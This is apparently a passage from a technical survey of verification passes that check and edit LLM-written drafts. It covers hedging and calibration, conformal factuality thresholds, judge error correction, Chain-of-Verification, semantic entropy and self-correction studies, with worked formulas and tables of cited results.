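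Even without a source, a hedge is useful only if it appears where the model is more likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues point out that if a model hedges everything, readers can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how well wording tracks accuracy by having three models add a phrase of certainty or doubt to their answers to multiple-choice questions. Averaged over five languages, GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded as certain, and these were only slightly more accurate than its other answers. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 49% of the answers it worded as certain, which were no more accurate than the rest. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

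Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if in their own way. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, measured as the share of newly sampled answers that did not contradict the sentence. Average confidence differed little between phrases, and the same phrase could reflect different levels of confidence in different tasks.

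Whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B hedge at all is a much better guide to their confidence than whether they choose "probably" or "possibly". When phrases were ranked from least to most confident in different tasks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini and 0.88 for Qwen. Those figures counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and without it the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27.

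Numerical confidence ratings have a similar weakness. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a test in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. The ratings in Selective Abstraction were good enough to rank claims, with a score of 0.74 for gpt-oss-120b, where 0.5 is chance, but they are not reliable as probabilities. In the Heyward-Bey biography, 46% of the claims were still unsupported at a threshold of 95.

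The editor should therefore not choose its own hedges. A developer can define one or two phrases, tie each to a verdict or score range from the checker, and measure on a labelled sample how often claims with each phrase are wrong. Each phrase then has a known meaning, at least for that checker and that kind of text.

#### How readers respond

Hedges can make readers less likely to rely on an answer, but the effect varies by language. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked them to choose between relying on the model and looking the answer up. Participants relied on about 65% of the answers that began with confident wording and a smaller share of the hedged ones. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedges are more common in ordinary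 speech, than in English.

According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on statements with words such as "definitely". So if a verification pass hedges only some claims, readers will probably take every unhedged sentence as confirmed. If the checker has missed an error in one of those sentences, the hedges elsewhere may make the error more convincing.

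Where the warning appears also affects how people use the answer. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. Marking relations or the whole answer, but not individual words, also made people less confident in their own final answers.

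Saying specifically what is missing might work better than expressing general doubt. "The log does not give the cause" shows readers what to look up, whereas "possibly after a power surge" doesn't, and it suggests an unsupported cause. Neither experiment tested this kind of wording.

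## Setting the threshold and measuring the result

A checker can miss unsupported claims and flag supported ones. Whether a verification pass improves a draft depends on how often the checker makes each error and on how many unsupported claims the draft contains.

### What a pass gains and loses

Let u be the share of a draft's claims that are unsupported. Let r be the detection rate, which is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and f the false-removal rate, which is the share of supported claims that it flags. If the editor deletes every flagged claim, the unsupported share of the final text is

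> u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

The numerator counts the unsupported claims that the checker misses, and the denominator counts all the claims that remain. The table gives this fraction for two drafts of 100 claims each, with a checker that detects 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones.

| | Weak draft (u = 20%) | Good draft (u = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims deleted | 14 of 20 | 1.4 of 2 |
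| Supported claims deleted | 8 of 80 | 9.8 of 98 |
| Unsupported share afterwards | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Supported claims lost per unsupported claim deleted | 0.6 | 7 |

In both drafts, the pass cuts the ratio of unsupported to supported claims to a third of its original value, since it always multiplies that ratio by (1 − r)/(1 − f). But it removes 8 good claims along with 14 bad ones from the weak draft, and about 7 good claims for each bad one from the good draft. The same checker is therefore less worth running when the writer is better. To lose as few good claims per bad claim removed in the good draft as in the weak one, the checker would need a false-removal rate below 1%.

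Losing seven correct claims to remove one hallucinated claim may still be acceptable if the hallucination is an invented drug dose, but it probably isn't if the text is a product description.

A flag is less reliable in a good draft than in a weak one. In the weak draft, 14 of the 22 flagged claims (64%) are unsupported, close to the 66% of GPT-4's "unsupported" verdicts that George and Stuhlmüller agreed with. In the good draft, only one flag in eight is right. Searching again before deleting a claim, or generalizing it instead of deleting it, therefore matters most for good drafts.

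The value of u varies widely between tasks. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models difficult questions and follow-ups, and required a citation for each factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest overall error rate, yet about 30% of its claims on law, research and medicine either cited a source the judge could not confirm or went beyond what the source contained. The paper also cites a rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models on an older test about well-documented topics. Newer models have replaced all of these, but such a large gap between tasks is a good reason to measure u on one's own drafts before adding a pass.

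The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when the draft improves. They probably don't, because a better writer makes fewer obvious errors and the remaining ones are harder to detect. That would make the pass worth even less on good drafts.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

If the checker scores each claim instead of returning a yes-or-no verdict, the developer has to choose the minimum score for keeping a claim. A higher threshold removes more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. Even so, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that asking a model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and that using several responses per claim helped further.

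*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes conformal factuality, a method for setting the threshold so that a chosen share of the final texts contain no unsupported claims.

1. The model answers n calibration prompts, and a second prompt splits each answer into claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a number. The best one tested samples five new answers at a temperature of 1.0 and counts how many of them contain the claim.
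3. People label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest one that removes every unsupported claim. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim.
5. The developer sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
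6. In each new answer, the system deletes the claims that score below this threshold, and the model merges the rest into a text.

With 50 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the chosen threshold is the 41st-lowest calibration threshold. A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the chosen threshold is high enough for the new answer is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

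This argument holds even if the scores are poor. Unsupported claims then often score highly, which raises the threshold, and the system deletes more claims to meet its target. However, a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration answers and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the rule deletes everything.

Selective Abstraction has its own procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a target risk.

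Mohri and Hashimoto tested conformal factuality on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three collections. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no unsupported claims from roughly 25% to 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

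### What the guarantee covers

The target applies to whole texts, so each claim must meet a much higher standard. At 80%, four texts in five must contain no unsupported claims. If a text has 20 claims and their errors are independent, each claim must be supported about 98.9% of the time.

The guarantee is also an average over many calibration sets and many new prompts, so it does not apply to any particular text, subject or threshold. It holds if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the result varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation arose because each half held only 25 answers.

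*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, by Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), shows that an average can conceal large differences between subjects. They set one threshold for texts on eight subjects, aiming for 80% of the texts to be free of unsupported claims. With the open model Gemma 3 12B, 88% of the texts about films were free of such claims, but only 65% of those about artworks were. Adjusting the threshold to each prompt brought all eight subjects to between 78% and 81%, without deleting more text overall.

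The meaning of "supported" depends on how the people or models labelling the calibration claims interpreted it. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as acceptable, so their filter can meet its target while leaving opinions in the text. Labels can also be wrong. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the labeller, and in a check of 40 claims, most of its disagreements with people were over true claims it had labelled false. Mislabelling one high-scoring claim this way raises the safe threshold for the entire answer. If a labeller wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, 64% of error-free answers with 20 claims will have at least one claim labelled false. The guarantee still holds relative to the labels, but the system deletes a lot of sound text to meet it.

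The proof covers the list of surviving claims, and covers the finished text only if merging them adds and drops nothing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a language model to smooth the text can bring invented claims back, which is another reason to check the edited sentences.

### What happens when conditions change

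Calibration and test cases stop being exchangeable when users start asking harder questions, when the writer model changes, or when someone adjusts a setting. Tests from 2026 show that the guarantee can then fail by a wide margin.

Chen and colleagues ran the filter with a reference text for every prompt, so their experiment closely resembles a verification pass with a source. They compared thresholds calibrated on GPT-4's answers with those calibrated on answers from the model under test. The GPT-4 thresholds often let through more errors than the target allowed, especially in mathematics. Some small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another seemed to work with the GPT-4 thresholds, but they did so by deleting far more true claims, and the result did not hold when other models wrote the answers.

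In a harsher test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free texts dropped sharply. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back to the target but left many more of the final texts empty. Similarly, if a developer calibrated the threshold on low-temperature drafts and then raised the writer's temperature, the new drafts would contain more unsupported claims than the threshold allowed for.

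A change in the scoring model's temperature can cause a similar problem. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), by Doula and Mühlhäuser, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. The system returned a set of answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. On the hardest test, with the models running at a temperature of 0.5, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the thresholds had been calibrated under the same settings. With thresholds calibrated at other temperatures or levels of numerical precision, that rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The average drops were smaller on the other three tests.

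The likely reason is that a cut-off suited to the flat probabilities at T = 2 is far too strict at T = 0.5 for a right answer that the model ranks third. Choosing from a list is a different task from filtering claims, but a checker that uses token probabilities as scores faces the same problem. The developer should fix the checker's temperature before calibrating the cut-off.

Recalibration can require little labelled data. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies a related method to the answers of reasoning models. For two of the models, thresholds calibrated on an easier set of problems produced several times the permitted errors on a harder set. Recalibrating with 25 labelled prompts from the harder set brought the errors back under control in every case, but the system then answered fewer questions.

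### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half of the claims in the biographies they filtered, but later tests of the same basic filter kept a much smaller share. Rubashevskii and colleagues found that at an 80% target, the filter deleted 81% to 82% of the correct claims from texts by two small models. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, applied it to existing answers, mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and compared it with their own method.

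| Target share of error-free texts | Medical claims kept by the basic filter | Medical claims kept by the new method | Biography claims kept by the basic filter | Biography claims kept by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 71% | 2% | 43% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 30% | 1% | 13% |

These studies used different scores, labels and texts from the original experiment, and any of these differences could explain why the filter kept so much less. The basic filter is fragile because one false claim with a high score determines the safe threshold for an entire answer. The new method combines scores from three models and sets a separate threshold for each group of similar texts. It keeps claims from the highest score down, as long as the product of their scores stays at or above the threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running product is 0.99,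 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims.

A threshold calibrated on one set of questions can miss its target on another. When Noh and colleagues calibrated on easier medical questions and tested on harder ones, only 65% to 77% of the texts in each group were free of errors, against a target of 80%. Reweighting the calibration answers to better match the new questions raised the range to 75–84%.

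Deleting claims does the most harm when they depend on each other. Emmenegger and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write biographies and solve mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.8, with GPT-4o scoring the claims. The basic filter met its targets, but at targets of 60% and above it left many of the mathematical solutions incomplete. A solution with a missing step may not reach its answer.

An alternative method samples 20 drafts, discards those whose combined claim scores are too low, and either returns one of the remaining drafts unedited or declines to answer. When it did answer, its mathematical solutions were more often complete than those with claims removed. However, a model judge rated the biographies with claims removed higher overall, because it preferred even a heavily cut biography to a refusal. High-temperature sampling suits this method because varied drafts give the system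 more to choose from, but the method needs 20 drafts per answer and fails if every draft contains errors.

### What to report

The supported share, the proportion of remaining claims that the evidence backs, is the obvious measure of success but a poor one by itself. An empty text contains no unsupported claims, so the usual scoring treats it as fully factual, as Chen and colleagues note. The table shows the supported share for possible edits of the pump draft, which had seven claims, three of them supported.

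| Text | Supported share | Original supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | 43% | 3 of 3 |
| "On 3 March the pump at Station 4 failed for 40 minutes. Staff restarted it by hand." | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| The same text without "by hand" | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| "On 3 March the pump at Station 4 failed." | 100% | 1 of 3 |
| Nothing | 100% by convention | 0 of 3 |

An evaluation of a verification pass needs at least four figures:

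- the supported share before and after the pass
- coverage
- the false-removal rate
- the variety of the texts before and after the pass.

Coverage and the false-removal rate overlap, but coverage counts every removed claim as a loss, while the false-removal rate counts only the supported ones. In the weak draft of 100 claims, the pass leaves 78, so coverage is 78% if every claim counts equally. Even a perfect checker would reduce coverage to 80%, because it would remove the 20 unsupported claims, which also count as information. The share of texts that come out empty is also worth reporting, as is a test of whether the text still serves its purpose. Chen and colleagues take the answers that contained enough correct information to settle the question before filtering, and count how many still do afterwards. This separates the damage done by the filter from the writer's shortcomings.

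Ten high-temperature drafts about the pump might blame ten different invented causes and so score well for variety, but a good verification pass could leave them almost identical. The useful measure is therefore the variety of the final texts. A developer could run the whole process ten times per prompt and calculate the average similarity between the results, as Jiang and colleagues did for chatbot answers. Counting the distinct supported facts across the ten texts, loosely following Massarelli and colleagues, would show whether the texts differ in substance or only in wording.

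### A fair experiment

A test of the two-pass method needs to compare four groups of drafts, generated at a low or a high temperature, with or without the verification pass.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| High against low temperature, both without the pass | How much variety and how many unsupported claims does the higher temperature add? |
| With against without the pass, at low temperature | Does the pass help drafts that contain few sampling errors? |
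| With against without the pass, at high temperature | How much of the added error does the pass remove, and how much of the variety? |
| High temperature with the pass against low temperature without it | Is the two-pass method better than simply writing cautiously? |
| High against low temperature, both with the pass | Is the higher temperature worth having if every draft gets checked anyway? |

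The last comparison is the one the method is most likely to lose. Anyone who can run a checker on a high-temperature draft can also run it on a low-temperature one, so the high temperature is justified only if it adds variety that survives the check.

Every group has to use the same amount of compute, because a rival method could use the compute that a verification pass takes for something else, such as writing several drafts and picking the best. Huang makes the same point about methods that reconsider an earlier choice, which get opportunities that a single run does not. An extra group that runs the checker at a high temperature would show whether the low temperature helps. The experiment should calibrate a separate threshold for each temperature.

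A test needs around 1,300 claims per group to distinguish an unsupported share of 7.7% from one of 5% by the usual statistical standards, and somewhat more in practice because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same drafts.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Work on revising finished claims is fairly scarce. Huang reviewed 116 works on reducing hallucination and its foundations and classified only five mainly under claim revision. Emmenegger and colleagues come close with filtered drafts at a temperature of 0.8, but they have no low-temperature group and do not measure variety. Fan and colleagues provide a hint about the groups without a verification pass, reporting that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperature settings. If that holds for ordinary drafts, a higher temperature adds few errors for the pass to remove.

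### When the judge is wrong

Measuring the result requires identifying which claims in the final texts are unsupported. When there are thousands of claims, another model usually does this, and its errors can be as large as the effect being measured.

Fan and colleagues built a judge that searches the web, opens the cited documents and reads the relevant parts in full. To test it, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. On whether the source backed the content of a claim, the students agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases, and the judge's verdicts matched their consensus in 87.9%. The verdicts of an older tool, which reads only the short extracts in search results, matched it in 81.8%. With this sample size, each figure has a typical sampling error of two to four percentage points, so the judge may be nearly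 as reliable as a second person or clearly worse.

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and misses 20% of unsupported ones. If a pass reduces the true unsupported share from 2% to 0.7%, the judge will report a fall from 6.5% to 5.5%. The pass removed two thirds of the problem, but it looks almost useless. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge reports an unsupported share m, wrongly rejects a share a of supported claims and misses a share b of unsupported ones, the true share is

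> u = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here (0.055 − 0.05) / 0.75 recovers the 0.7%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of a and b, and b is hard to estimate for good drafts because they contain few unsupported claims. In a hand-labelled sample of 500 claims with an unsupported share of 2%, only ten are unsupported.

Some judging errors make the verification pass look better than it is. A judge of the same kind as the checker tends to miss the same errors, which is also a weakness of George and Stuhlmüller's counts. A crude metric can also overstate how well a checker works. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues re-examined hallucination detectors that earlier researchers had evaluated with ROUGE, a score based on shared words. When they used a metric closer to human judgement, the measured performance of some established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. They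 also found that simple rules based on answer length rivalled complex detectors. A verification pass nearly always shortens the text, so an evaluation should include a control that cuts the same number of claims at random.

Using judges from a different model family, and not telling them which texts have been through the pass, would reduce these biases. People still need to label a sample of both the drafts and the edited texts, because a judge may accept vague claims more readily than specific ones, and its error rates on the drafts may not apply after editing.

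## When a model checks its draft against its own memory

Many drafts, such as a short biography written on request, have no source document, so the checker can compare them only with what the model learned in training. The pass then tests factuality rather than faithfulness to a source. This kind of check doesn't work for a draft like the pump report, because no model learned in training why the pump at Station 4 stopped.

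The case for asking a model to correct an error using the same memory that produced it rests on three premises.

1. Judging a finished statement is easier than writing a correct one.
2. A question in a new session escapes the influence of the draft's wording.
3. An error that came from an unlucky draw is unlikely to come up again.

If these hold, a model can find many of its own mistakes, but it will still miss a wrong answer that it gives no matter how the question is worded.

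### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known method of this kind is Chain-of-Verification, described in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024). One model carries out all four steps of the method.

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test its facts. If the draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, a question might be when the war started and ended.
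3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft to agree with the answers.

The versions of the method differ mainly in what is in the model's context in step 3. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in context. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so neither the draft nor the other answers can influence the answer. The factor+revise version adds a call for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the draft and reports any inconsistency.

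The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, and scored the results with an automatic fact-checker. The table shows the scores for biographies. The values in its last two columns are approximate because they come from multiplying the supported share by the average number of facts.

| Version | Supported share | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
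|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about 5% of the supported ones. Hiding the draft raised the share of supported facts by 3 percentage points, and the separate comparison added almost 8 more.

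Hiding the draft helps because an error already in the prompt influences what the model writes next, as in the snowballing experiment. The effect was clearer on a hard set of list questions, such as naming orchids found only in Vietnam. In the unchecked lists, 12% of the items were correct, compared with 15% after the joint version and 22% after the factored one.

Asking separate questions can also bring out knowledge that the model failed to use in its draft. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born. On 56 list questions of this type, about 17% of the names Llama listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. The two-step version reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced the average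 number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

The gap between 17% and 70% probably overstates the benefit for ordinary prose. To list politicians from a city, a model has to search its memory by place, whereas a question about one person's birthplace is a simple lookup. A model writing a biography already does the simple lookup when it mentions a birthplace, so asking again helps less.

All the models in these experiments used greedy decoding, so none of the errors came from random sampling. The gains therefore came from changing how the models were questioned. A draft written at a high temperature would also contain sampling errors, which should be easier to catch.

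A question that doesn't match the draft's claim can make the method reject a true statement. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate an inconsistency with a draft that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845 and a question about when Texas seceded from Mexico, which the model answers with 1836. Both dates are right, but for different events, so changing the draft to match the answer would introduce an error.

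The method also requires many model calls. Factor+revise needs one call for the draft, one per sentence to write the questions, and two per fact, so a ten-sentence biography with 17 facts takes 45 calls. The method did worse than Selective Abstraction in tests that included GPT-5.2, so newer models don't seem to have made it more competitive.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Chain-of-Verification relies little on the model judging whether a statement is true. The model answers an open question about the subject and then compares two answers. When Dhuliawala and colleagues instead used yes-or-no questions that contained the claim, 19% of the items on the hard lists were correct, compared with 22% for open questions. In a few examples they looked at, ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement whether it was right or wrong.

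*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests judging more directly. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered 7,227 trivia questions from memory at a temperature of 0 and got 75.5% right. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

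Gemma detected about a third of its errors, more than it could have detected from the probabilities it used when writing. Under greedy decoding, those probabilities are always highest for the answer the model chose, so they alone give no reason to reject it. Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference to recall and recognition in people, who may fail to remember a name but still notice that a suggested one is wrong. Gemma's result supports the premise that judging is easier, but only weakly, because it missed about two thirds of its errors.

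Deleting every answer that Gemma rejected would have reduced the share of wrong answers from 24.5% to about 18%. About 84% of the deletions would have been justified, but in a draft where 2% of the claims are wrong, only one in four deletions would be justified.

Asking Gemma for a second answer to each question raised its accuracy to 79.2%. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time. Gemma's stated confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. An editor that relies on memory should therefore usually delete or generalize a rejected claim rather than replace it with another specific detail.

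Models also seem to be worse at judging their own errors than other models'. Gemma rejected other plausible wrong answers more often than its own, but this could be because its own errors are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and allowed for differences in how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a checker that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

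Long reasoning does not necessarily solve this. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% when the reasoning was its own. Some of the difference may be due to how obvious the flaws were.

### Agreement between samples

Another way to use a model's memory is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers agree. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write a passage about a person at a temperature of 0, then sampled 20 more passages on the same subject at a temperature of 1. In one version of the method, a model checks whether each sample supports each sentence of the original passage. A sentence's score is the share of samples that don't support it, so a high score suggests a hallucination.

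In the earlier date example, the right date had a probability of 0.70 and three wrong dates had 0.10 each. If we ignore samples that leave out the date, the right date would score about 0.3 and each wrong date about 0.9, so the checker can easily separate them without being given the correct one.

Checking a draft against extra passages generated by the same model reverses the temperatures of the two-pass method. The extra passages need a temperature above zero, because otherwise they would all be the same and their agreement would mean nothing. Only the call that compares two texts can run at a low temperature.

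Texts can differ in wording but agree in substance, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings. They sample answers at a temperature of 1 and put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other. If P(c) is the share of the probability that falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

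> SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

The sum runs over all the groups. The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing and increases as the answers spread over more groups. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it works without token probabilities.

The table applies the simpler version to two questions. The answers are realistic, but the counts are made up for illustration.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Result |
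|---|---|---|---|
| Which protein does the drug sotorasib target? | Six give KRAS G12C (right) and four give KRAS G12D (wrong) | 0.67 | Flagged as doubtful |
| Who wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*? | All ten give Ian Fleming (wrong) | 0 | Passed |

The method detects the model's uncertainty about the drug, so it can flag a draft that happens to contain the wrong protein. It can't detect a stable error, such as consistently attributing John le Carré's novel to someone else, because the model passes the test as easily as it would if its answer were correct. *The Alignment Paradox* found stable errors like this in real models.

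For a longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split the draft into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. This method detected errors in 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks with shorter answers, semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.79 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

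Checking whether answers agree also produces false alarms. A model asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked doubtful.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods detect errors that a model repeats every time. They counted an error as repeated if all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. The scores in the table use the same scale and are averages over two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

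| Method | Errors that varied between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected them for agreement between samples. Asking for a verdict still detects some repeated errors, although its score falls from 0.79 to 0.66 because it detects them less well than the others. Agreement is the better check only for errors that vary between samples, so a pass without a source could reasonably also ask for a direct verdict to catch the repeated ones.

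Deleting everything that the samples disagree about removes a lot of correct text. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared this approach with Chain-of-Verification on biographies written by GPT-3, which contained about 7.1 supported and 8.5 unsupported facts each. Filtering with the better of two SelfCheckGPT versions left about 3.9 supported and 2.4 unsupported facts. Chain-of-Verification left about 6.2 and 2.8, so it removed nearly as many errors and kept far more correct facts.

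### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Much of the evidence against self-checking comes from experiments in which a model reviews its whole answer and then answers again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually reduced accuracy. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On 100 questions that required it to combine facts from memory, it fell from 49% to 43%. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, because many of the wrong options looked relevant and asking for a review led the model to switch to them.

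The researchers ran these two models at a temperature of 1 and two others at 0. Accuracy fell at both temperatures, so the low temperature did not make the review reliable.

Earlier studies had reported large gains, but some used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on the factual questions rose from 49% to 59%. GPT-4 could find some better answers, but it could not tell on its own which first answers to keep.

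These results are compatible with the gains from Chain-of-Verification. In the review experiments, the model saw its earlier answer and a request to look for problems, but it sees neither when it answers factored questions. The tasks also differed, since the model can't look up a calculation mistake by asking itself a simpler factual question.

A change in overall accuracy doesn't reveal how many answers the review fixed and how many it spoiled. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these separately for 29 open models. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes and H the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

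> Δ = (1 − A)R − A·H

Two of Zhang's results show why the first term matters less for a good writer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B on reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17% | 89% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 122 of 349 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

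Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with so many more right answers. At its rates, revising would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of its first answers were right.

Revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. On the reading questions, prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer led it to replace more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. The formula applies to biographies too, but these rates may not, because none of the tasks tests recall of facts.

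Newer models do better where they can check an answer by rule. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models at a temperature of 0. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is hard to do but easy to check by trying the values. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

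On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which the model cannot check by rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points but abandoned nearly two thirds of the answers it had right at first, which looks more like guessing again than finding errors.

Other recent tests also show a difference between reasoning and recall. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), having a model rework its explanation of an answer consistently made errors easier to identify in mathematics, but not in factual questions. It did help with factual questions once a separate fact-checker had verified the individual claims. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports better results for unaided self-correction, with significant gains, particularly on tasks that need several steps of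 reasoning or specialist knowledge. Methods that used outside sources gave steadier results.

### Which errors a check from memory can catch

Suppose the model writes a draft at high temperature, and the checker then answers, at T = 0, a fresh question about each detail. If the model's most likely answer is right, the check will catch every error that sampling added. If that answer is wrong, the check will always pass it and will reject the right answer whenever sampling happens to produce it.

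If an editor replaced every mismatched detail with the checker's answer, the finished text would contain much the same facts as a draft written at T = 0 and would be no more accurate. The benefit of using two passes would be more varied wording and topics, which may well be what the user wanted.

Chain-of-Verification can improve on a cautious draft when the draft's format or earlier sentences caused an error that the model would not make when answering a separate question. It leaves stable errors, which the model repeats even when the question is reworded.

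A model's check against its own memory is likely to find less as models improve. Stable errors, which a model repeats across samples, may make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Li, in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did.

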